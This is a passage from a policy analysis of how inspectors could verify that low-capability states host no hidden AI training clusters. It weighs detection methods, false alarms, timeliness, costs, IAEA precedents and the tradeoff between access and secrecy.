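Inspectors could instead investigate whenever any method raised an alarm, as the combined detection figures above assume. With four independent methods, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 19% of innocent countries would set off at least one alarm, or roughly 28 of the 150 low-capability states. If the four methods together found 97% of clusters and the prior was 1%, only 5% of the flagged countries would actually host a cluster. It would make sense to use this looser rule for steps that don't intrude on the country, such as ordering another satellite image, and to require two independent signs before demanding a visit.

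False alarms should become less common over time in a small country. Once inspectors have visited a suspicious building and found that it is a cold store or a bitcoin mine, they can put it on a list and check only for changes. A country with thousands of large buildings would keep producing new false alarms.

If the government won't let inspectors resolve an alarm, the search isn't clean, and the rule for clean searches doesn't apply. The chance of a cluster stays at the level the alarm raised it to, and an unexplained refusal might raise it further.

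### Will the evidence come in time?

Panda and McKeon describe the IAEA's core purpose as the timely detection of a diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. An AI inspectorate would need its own definitions of "timely" and "significant". For a cluster, "timely" should mean before the training run ends.

Suppose a search finds 90% of clusters within a year, and is equally likely to find one on any day that some part of the project is under way. Suppose also that inspectors need 22 days to enter a building after first suspecting it, as in the earlier example. To get inside before training ends, they must first suspect the building at least 22 days before then.

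| What inspectors can observe before training ends | Days in which a suspicion would be early enough | Chance of entry in time |
|---|---|---|
| The large cluster's 29-day run (10^26 FLOP) | 7 | 4% |
| The small cluster's 41-day run (10^25 FLOP) | 19 | 11% |
| Two months of installation in an existing building, then the small cluster's run | 79 | 39% |
| 20 months of construction, then the large cluster's run | 615 | 98% |

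The same search gives results from 4% to 98%, depending on how early there is something to see. The last row uses the construction time of Huawei's campus at Horinger. Assuming a constant rate is a simplification. Construction is visible in satellite images but barely shows up in electricity data, and an honest grid operator would notice the large cluster within hours after it starts up. Even then, seven days are too few unless the agreement allows much faster entry.

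A clean result also goes out of date. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone starts to set up a cluster, there is a 0.5% chance that someone will have done so within six months of the search. That is more than the 0.2% chance that a cluster was already there but missed by a search with a 90% detection rate. Past a certain point, inspectors therefore learn more by searching again than by making a single search more thorough. They should also date each finding by its oldest essential evidence. An assessment published in December that relies on the previous year's import statistics provides little evidence about chips that arrived in the summer.

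### Published estimates of what would stay hidden

No one has published a detection probability for a whole country, but several groups have estimated how much computing power would escape an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten put total production at 20.2 million chips and can identify the owning company for 15.7 million of them. They expect that much of the remaining 4.5 million can be traced too, leaving roughly a million, which they treat as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is loose, since a million chips would equal ten large example clusters if each chip is as powerful as an H100. It also assumes that a chip with a known owner is where the owner says it is.

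A researcher on the team behind the MIRI draft guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected worldwide, but stresses that nobody knows. The low end would fill one small example cluster, and the high end five large ones. The guess includes chips hidden before the agreement began and pooled gaming chips, and the researcher expects the number to fall as old chips break. It rests on judgment about how well supply-chain checks, images and whistleblowers would work together, and it assumes that world leaders fear superhuman AI enough to accept intrusive inspections.

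The top of the range may be too low for the first months of an agreement, since Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China alone is higher. Those chips would count as hidden only if China did not declare them.

The most detailed estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China jointly supervise AI development, and one of its supplements covers covert projects. A reader's comment under *Plan A*, the group's follow-up post on further research, quotes the supplement's main result. A competent Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents.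 The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the interval is 200,000 to 2.8 million.

The word "unambiguous" matters a lot here because American analysts might strongly suspect a diversion well inside that range, so the estimate doesn't show how much could go unnoticed. According to a reply under the post, the 1.5 million is the figure before accounting for detection. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

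Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, argues that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most chips are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC should lead to most of the others. The estimate is plausible for chips sold openly, but it relies on the same sales records that smugglers and front companies have already falsified.

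Neither the MIRI guess nor the Chinese estimate applies directly to a low-capability state. China has millions of chips and makes its own, so a diversion could pass for an accounting error. The example country has no declared stock to divert from, so inspectors there would be looking for 7,000 chips where none have been declared, which is easier than looking for 7,000 missing from several million.

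A worldwide total doesn't show where the chips are, so turning it into a prior for one country takes further guesses. Suppose 300,000 H100-equivalents are hidden, a tenth of them are in low-capability states, and their owners keep them in groups of 7,000. That makes about four small clusters among 150 states, or a prior of just under 3% for each state. If half the hidden chips were in such states, the prior would be 14%.

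A state needs only a building, electricity and a tenant to host a training cluster, even if it can't develop models itself. *Introducing Plan A* gives low-capability states little attention, on the grounds that no country besides the United States and China can do much with AI, which may be true of developing models. The plan would also place data centers in other countries as a share of the benefits. A large declared data center makes a state harder to clear, because it provides a legitimate explanation for server shipments and rising electricity use.

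### How much confidence is enough?

A small chance of a hidden cluster in each state adds up across many states. If 150 states each have a 0.2% chance of hosting one after a clean search, and these chances are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one does. To be 95% sure that none does, inspectors would have to lower each state's chance to 0.03%. If the prior is 2% per state, that requires a detection probability of about 98%. In the illustration above, inspectors reach that level only for the large cluster under a cooperative government. The 2% prior is pessimistic, since it implies three hidden clusters among the 150 states, but a lower figure would be no better supported.

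Calculations like this can show what a search achieves, but they can't determine how much doubt a government should accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of the talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so each side would need to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

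Neither three nor seven inspections would have come close to giving certainty. If 50 tremors a year had been ambiguous and one of them had been a secret test, three inspections chosen at random would have had a 6% chance of including it, and seven a 14% chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but the difference between three and seven still looks small compared with the doubt that would have remained in either case.

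The talks didn't produce a complete ban. The treaty signed later in 1963 left out underground tests, the only kind that would have required intrusive inspections. An AI agreement could likewise restrict only clusters large enough for outsiders to find without much help from the host. On the illustrative figures, the size threshold would fall between the two example clusters.

Daley also warns that giving inspectors more access increases assurance but exposes secrets that a rival could use. Restricting access leaves some doubt, which domestic opponents of an agreement can cite to demand more assurance. Daley is discussing a deal in which the United States and China declare their large training runs to each other. The conflict between access and secrecy should be milder in a low-capability state, which has no frontier AI secrets of its own, though it may have military sites and foreign tenants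 to protect.

Panda and McKeon are more hopeful about imperfect verification. They argue that the graver a technology's possible consequences, the harder it is for governments to stop worrying about worst-case scenarios, and that American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. They think good verification helps governments avoid planning for the worst. By that reasoning, a search that lowers the chance of a hidden cluster from 2% to 0.2% would be well worthwhile if rival governments would otherwise act as though the cluster existed.

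Whether the remaining 0.2% matters depends on how those governments respond to it. A government that compares it with the initial 2% should be reassured, but one that treats any possibility as a threat will keep preparing for it, however good the search. Both reactions appear in the nuclear record, and Daley is right that opponents of an agreement have a reason to encourage the second.

One can also ask how much detection it takes to discourage cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows an idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who study opponents willing to cheat only if they can avoid being caught. Such an opponent holds back when:

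*Detection probability × cost of being caught > gain from cheating*

If a state would lose ten times as much by being caught as it would gain from the cluster, a detection probability just above 10% is enough to deter it. Even the search for a small, concealed cluster, which succeeds 52% of the time in the illustration, would be more than adequate. Deterrence also lowers the prior probability that a cluster exists. If it cut that probability from 2% to 0.5% for a small, concealed cluster, the probability remaining after a clean search would be 0.24% instead of 1%.

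The argument is weaker for low-capability states than for a pair of rivals. When a foreign power owns the cluster, the penalties may fall on the host while the owner denies involvement. A government that expects a decisive advantage from superhuman AI may also value that advantage above any penalty others could credibly threaten.

How much doubt is tolerable depends on what a hidden cluster could do. The AI Futures Project can accept more than 1% of the world's chips going missing because it expects progress with so few to be slow. It estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power slows an AI-driven acceleration of research about sixfold, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. The project concludes in *Introducing Plan A* that a covert Chinese program would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues, who regard the absolute number of unmonitored chips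 as the danger, would accept far fewer missing chips. Under either view, the standard should tighten as algorithms improve. A 1% chance that the example country hides 7,000 chips may be acceptable now, but not once that many chips can train a frontier model.

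## How cheaply could the evidence be gathered?

A yearly check of the example country might cost about $190,000, roughly a thousandth of the price of the small cluster's chips. Most of that would pay for analysts' time. The estimate assumes inspectors buy satellite images of only a small part of the country, because sharp images of all of it would cost at least $1.5 million.

### Paying only for the images that matter

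Commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, depending on the place, resolution and seller, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The table uses $300 as the high price and compares imaging the whole example country once with imaging 100 selected places: 30 substations able to supply 10 MW, 10 power plants and 60 construction sites. These counts and the minimum order of 25 square kilometers per place are assumptions.

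| Images bought | Area | Cost at $15 per km² | Cost at $300 per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country, once | 100,000 km² | $1.5 million | $30 million |
| 100 squares, 5 km on each side | 2,500 km² | $37,500 | $750,000 |
| 100 squares, 10 km on each side | 10,000 km² | $150,000 | $3 million |

Inspectors would choose the construction sites from free Sentinel-2 images, which are also quicker to search. The whole country is a billion pixels at 10 meters per pixel, compared with 400 billion at 50 centimeters.

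This screening cuts the cost of images by 97.5%, but it leaves most of the country without a sharp image. A square 5 kilometers wide reaches only 2.5 kilometers from the substation at its center, and a 10 MW building could easily be farther along the line. If its owner had converted an old factory, the free images might not show any change either. Squares twice as wide would cover four times the area for another $112,500 at the low price, which seems reasonable every few years. Random squares are much poorer value, because spending $75,000 on 5,000 square kilometers outside the list would give inspectors about a 5% chance of photographing a site that the list had missed.

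Epoch AI already works in much this way. Its analysts look through free images first, then buy existing high-resolution images or order new ones through a broker. They also use AI tools to search permits and other documents for an address, so they may not need to buy images of a whole district.

### A budget for one country

The other costs are harder to estimate. Suppose an analyst costs $200,000 a year, including office and software, or $4,000 for each of 50 working weeks. The utility provides electricity data for free, and subscriptions to detailed trade records cost $10,000.

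The IAEA's spending gives a rough price for a visit. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €68.6 million to the IAEA's three inspection divisions for 2026. In 2023, the IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field. Dividing the 2026 budget by the 2023 days gives about €4,800 a day, or about $5,500 at an assumed $1.15 to the euro. If that is the price of one inspector's day, four inspectors traveling and working for five days would cost $110,000. The table uses an assumed rate of one such visit every five years.

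| Item | Analyst time | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity data | 3 weeks | $12,000 |
| Trade and suppliers' records | 4 weeks | $26,000 |
| Free satellite images | 8 weeks | $32,000 |
| Commercial images of 100 places, at $15 per km² | 10 weeks | $77,500 |
| Questions to the government and a yearly report | 5 weeks | $20,000 |
| Site visit, one year in five | – | $22,000 |
| **Total** | **30 weeks** | **$189,500** |

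The first year would cost more, because analysts would need older high-resolution images for comparison. A year with a visit would cost about $280,000. If images cost $300 per square kilometer, the yearly total would rise to about $900,000, so the price of images matters more than any other assumption here.

Analysis may well become cheaper. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that software now substantially reduces the time inspectors spend reviewing images from the agency's surveillance cameras. If software halved the analysts' work in the example country, the yearly check would cost about $130,000.

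### Which checks should come first?

Checking both electricity and trade records costs $38,000. At the illustrative detection rates used earlier, these checks would detect 99% of large clusters in a year if the government cooperated. They are a sensible place to start because seven weeks of work might almost settle whether there is a large cluster.

The same records would reveal only about a third of small clusters that a government was concealing. Adding both kinds of satellite image would raise that by 13 percentage points, to 47%, for another $109,500, almost three times the cost of the records. The images are still worth buying because they can show construction months before a training run begins, and the government can't edit them.

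Inspectors should be careful about making each check depend on the one before. If they bought commercial images only when trade data looked suspicious, they would never photograph a cluster whose chips were imported under a false description. The records, free images and yearly set of commercial images should therefore cover every state. Extra images and visits can wait until there is a reason for suspicion.

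### A hundred states

Monitoring 100 states like the example country would cost $19 million a year and require 60 analysts. Inspectors would make 20 visits a year, enough to visit every state that triggered an alarm if each of four methods had a 5% false-alarm rate, as in the earlier illustration.

Real states vary widely in size. Niger covers almost 1.3 million square kilometers, so a single pass over it at $15 per square kilometer would cost as much as the whole program for 100 states. With screening, the cost depends mainly on how many substations and building sites a country has, and a large desert adds little to it.

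The estimated cost of images may be too low. The IAEA's satellite imagery unit has €2.9 million in the regular budget for 2026, and the agency acquired 1,768 commercial images in 2023. Dividing the budget by that number gives about $1,900 per image, including the analysts, compared with $775 in the country budget. The program for 100 states would need 10,000 images a year, more than five times as many as the IAEA acquired. At the IAEA's rate, these images would raise the program's total cost from $19 million to about $30 million. The comparison is rough because the unit also does other work and images of nuclear sites may take longer to interpret.

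An inspectorate would also need managers, lawyers, secure computers and people to maintain them. If these doubled the cost, the total would be $38 million to $60 million a year. The table compares this with two existing systems.

| Program | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Checks of 100 low-capability states, with overhead | $38–60 million |
| IAEA nuclear verification, 2026 | about $197 million |
| Of which satellite imagery unit | $3.4 million |
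| Preparatory organization for the nuclear test-ban treaty | roughly $130 million |

The IAEA has agreements with 191 states, but ordinary safeguards in Iran alone take 15% of the inspection divisions' budget. One uncooperative state could likewise cost an AI inspectorate as much as dozens of others. The IAEA also lists €40 million of verification work for 2026 that its regular budget doesn't cover, including €1.7 million for satellite imagery.

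The nuclear test-ban organization spends much of its money on a worldwide network, designed to have 337 stations and laboratories, to detect explosions and sample the air. Its sensors can cover many countries at once because a nuclear explosion sends out waves that cross borders. A training cluster sends out no comparable signal, so inspectors have to pay to check each country separately. The nearest equivalent would be a worldwide inventory of chips, whose cost would depend on the number of chips and owners rather than the number of states.

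### The exemption for states with little nuclear material

Exempting states that seem harmless would be cheaper. Nuclear safeguards have had such an exemption since 1974. States with little or no nuclear material, and none in a nuclear facility, could add a small quantities protocol to their safeguards agreement, which suspended most of the agreement's detailed procedures.

The suspended rules included the ones needed to check whether a state qualified. A state didn't have to submit an initial report of its nuclear material, and the IAEA couldn't carry out inspections there (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022, *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*). In effect, the agency granted the exemption unless it happened to have information that cast doubt on the state's eligibility.

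In September 2005, the IAEA's board recognized that the protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system. According to the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), the board made three changes. A state that has or plans a nuclear facility can't have the revised protocol. A state with the revised protocol must report its nuclear material and declare any new facility as soon as it decides to build it, and the IAEA can inspect the state. The revised protocol is still fairly light, since a state can combine its reports on nuclear material into one a year.

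But the board couldn't rewrite protocols already in force on its own, because each is an agreement with a particular state. In June 2025, almost 20 years later, 86 states had the revised version and 13 still had the original, according to the IAEA. The agency says it can no longer draw any safeguards conclusion for those 13. The EU (2026) complained to the IAEA's board in June 2026 that some states still had the outdated text.

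An AI agreement that exempted low-capability states could easily repeat this mistake. A state would qualify because it had no large data center on record, and the exemption would then stop inspectors from checking whether the record was right. A lack of reports from that state would not be evidence that it had no such data center.

A state's position can also change. Saudi Arabia gave up its small quantities protocol in November 2024 after deciding to rely more on nuclear energy, according to *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* (2025) by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. A nuclear power program takes many years, which leaves time to change the legal terms, but someone could fit out an existing building with the small example cluster in a couple of months.

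Exempting the example country from visits would save inspectors only $22,000 a year, or 12% of the budget, since most of the evidence comes from records or from outside the country. So there is little reason to give up the right to visit. Lighter rules could reduce paperwork by requiring only one short report a year, plus notice of any large data center as soon as someone decides to build it. The lighter rules would lapse automatically once that decision is made. Writing them into the agreement, with a way to update them for everyone at once, would avoid two decades of separate negotiations.

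Inspectors can still give some states more attention than others. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to acquire material for a weapon, and gives more attention to routes that would take two years or less than to those that would take five or more. For AI, inspectors could rank states by the largest load the grid could supply. Technical skill would be a poor basis because a foreign tenant can bring its own engineers. A country with 20 MW to spare could not run the large cluster from its grid, so inspectors there could concentrate on small sites and on anyone building a power plant.

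### What would the state have to do?

A state with no frontier training cluster would still have to declare that every year. A useful declaration would list all data centers above a few megawatts, the largest electricity customers, and imports and re-exports of servers. Inspectors could not test the claim without these details.

In the example country, this might take three weeks of staff time at the utility, four at the customs service, and five at the ministry that compiles the declaration and answers questions. At an assumed $1,000 a week, those 12 weeks would cost about $12,000. The utility already has to bill its customers, and a country with a peak demand of 600 MW can have at most 120 customers drawing 5 MW each at the peak. Customs records would take more work if officers had entered servers under several codes. After the first year, the utility and the customs service could mostly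 report what had changed.

Twelve weeks is little for a large government, but it could be a burden for a small ministry where one official handles several treaties. The IAEA's experience suggests that states need help with such duties. For 2026, it planned about €4.6 million of training and advice for national safeguards authorities, but had regular funding for less than €1 million of it. An AI inspectorate could reduce the work by filling in the declaration from public records and asking the government to correct it. Officials would still have to sign the result, so that a false declaration would itself be a violation.

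### Who would gather the evidence?

Few states own satellites that can take sharp enough images, but anyone with the money can usually buy such images. The IAEA relies on commercial images too, and its analysts can pick them from a seller's online catalog.

Independent groups such as Epoch AI can also do some of the work. The Open Nuclear Network's *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification* describes how that network used commercial images to follow activity at selected nuclear test sites, including North Korea's, from July 2023 to March 2024. But the British government supported that project, so a government that distrusts Britain might not accept the findings.

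Commercial images have an advantage over secret intelligence because other people can check them. If inspectors published the date and coordinates of an image, a doubtful government could buy the same one for $375 at the prices above and have its own analysts examine it. Two analysts might still disagree about whether a row of boxes is cooling equipment, but the purchased copy would show that nobody had fabricated the boxes.

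An inspectorate should also buy satellite imagery from sellers in several countries. Vantor is American and Airbus is European, and their governments could restrict what they sell. Having several sellers matters most when the suspected cluster belongs to a power that has influence over one of them.

Whoever gathers the evidence also needs reliable funding. In June 2026, the EU (2026) expressed deep concern that the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the IAEA's members had not paid that year's contributions, including some of those that owed the most. A program costing $60 million a year could run out of money too, and a large state that disliked its findings could withhold payment. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring contributions a year or two in advance.

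### Does access expose less where there is little computing?

Governments may refuse cheap checks because of what the checks would reveal. Daley draws here on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is so rare because the access needed for verification can also reveal weaknesses that an adversary could exploit in a later crisis or war. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

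Put simply, two governments can agree on verification only if:

*Access needed to reassure others ≤ access the state can safely give*

Even when both sides want a limit, no amount of access will satisfy them both if inspectors must see enough to make the state vulnerable. A frontier developer's data center is a hard case because its owner may have to reveal something about the model, the methods or the customers to show that a declared training run follows the rules.

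The left side should be smaller in the example country, where inspectors only need to find out whether certain hardware exists. Much of the evidence also comes from what Harack and colleagues call unilateral verification, such as satellite images, which doesn't require the state's cooperation. Foreign export records don't require it either. A hostile neighbor could already obtain the images, so an inspectorate reveals little by buying them.

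Other secrets may matter more. Detailed electricity data could show which substations supply an army base or the capital's water pumps. Customs records could reveal military purchases, and an ordinary data center may hold bank and ministry files. A small state with a stronger rival next door might worry about these secrets more than a great power would, because it has fewer bases and power lines and would find them harder to replace.

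The inspectorate could limit what it collects. Monthly bills for customers above 5 MW would cover both example clusters without revealing how power flows through the rest of the grid. Inspectors could not use them to spot smaller sites, which matters if someone spreads a training run over many countries. Inspectors could also leave the detailed records in the utility's office and take away only the answer to a specific question, though this would add a few days of travel.

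The argument is much stronger when a foreign government or company rents space in the country. The secrets inside then belong to the tenant, and the host may depend on that tenant for money or protection. The host might therefore refuse access even if an inspection would not harm it directly. Agreements could address this in advance by requiring every lease for a large data center to allow inspections, so a tenant that would not let inspectors count its servers would have to go elsewhere.
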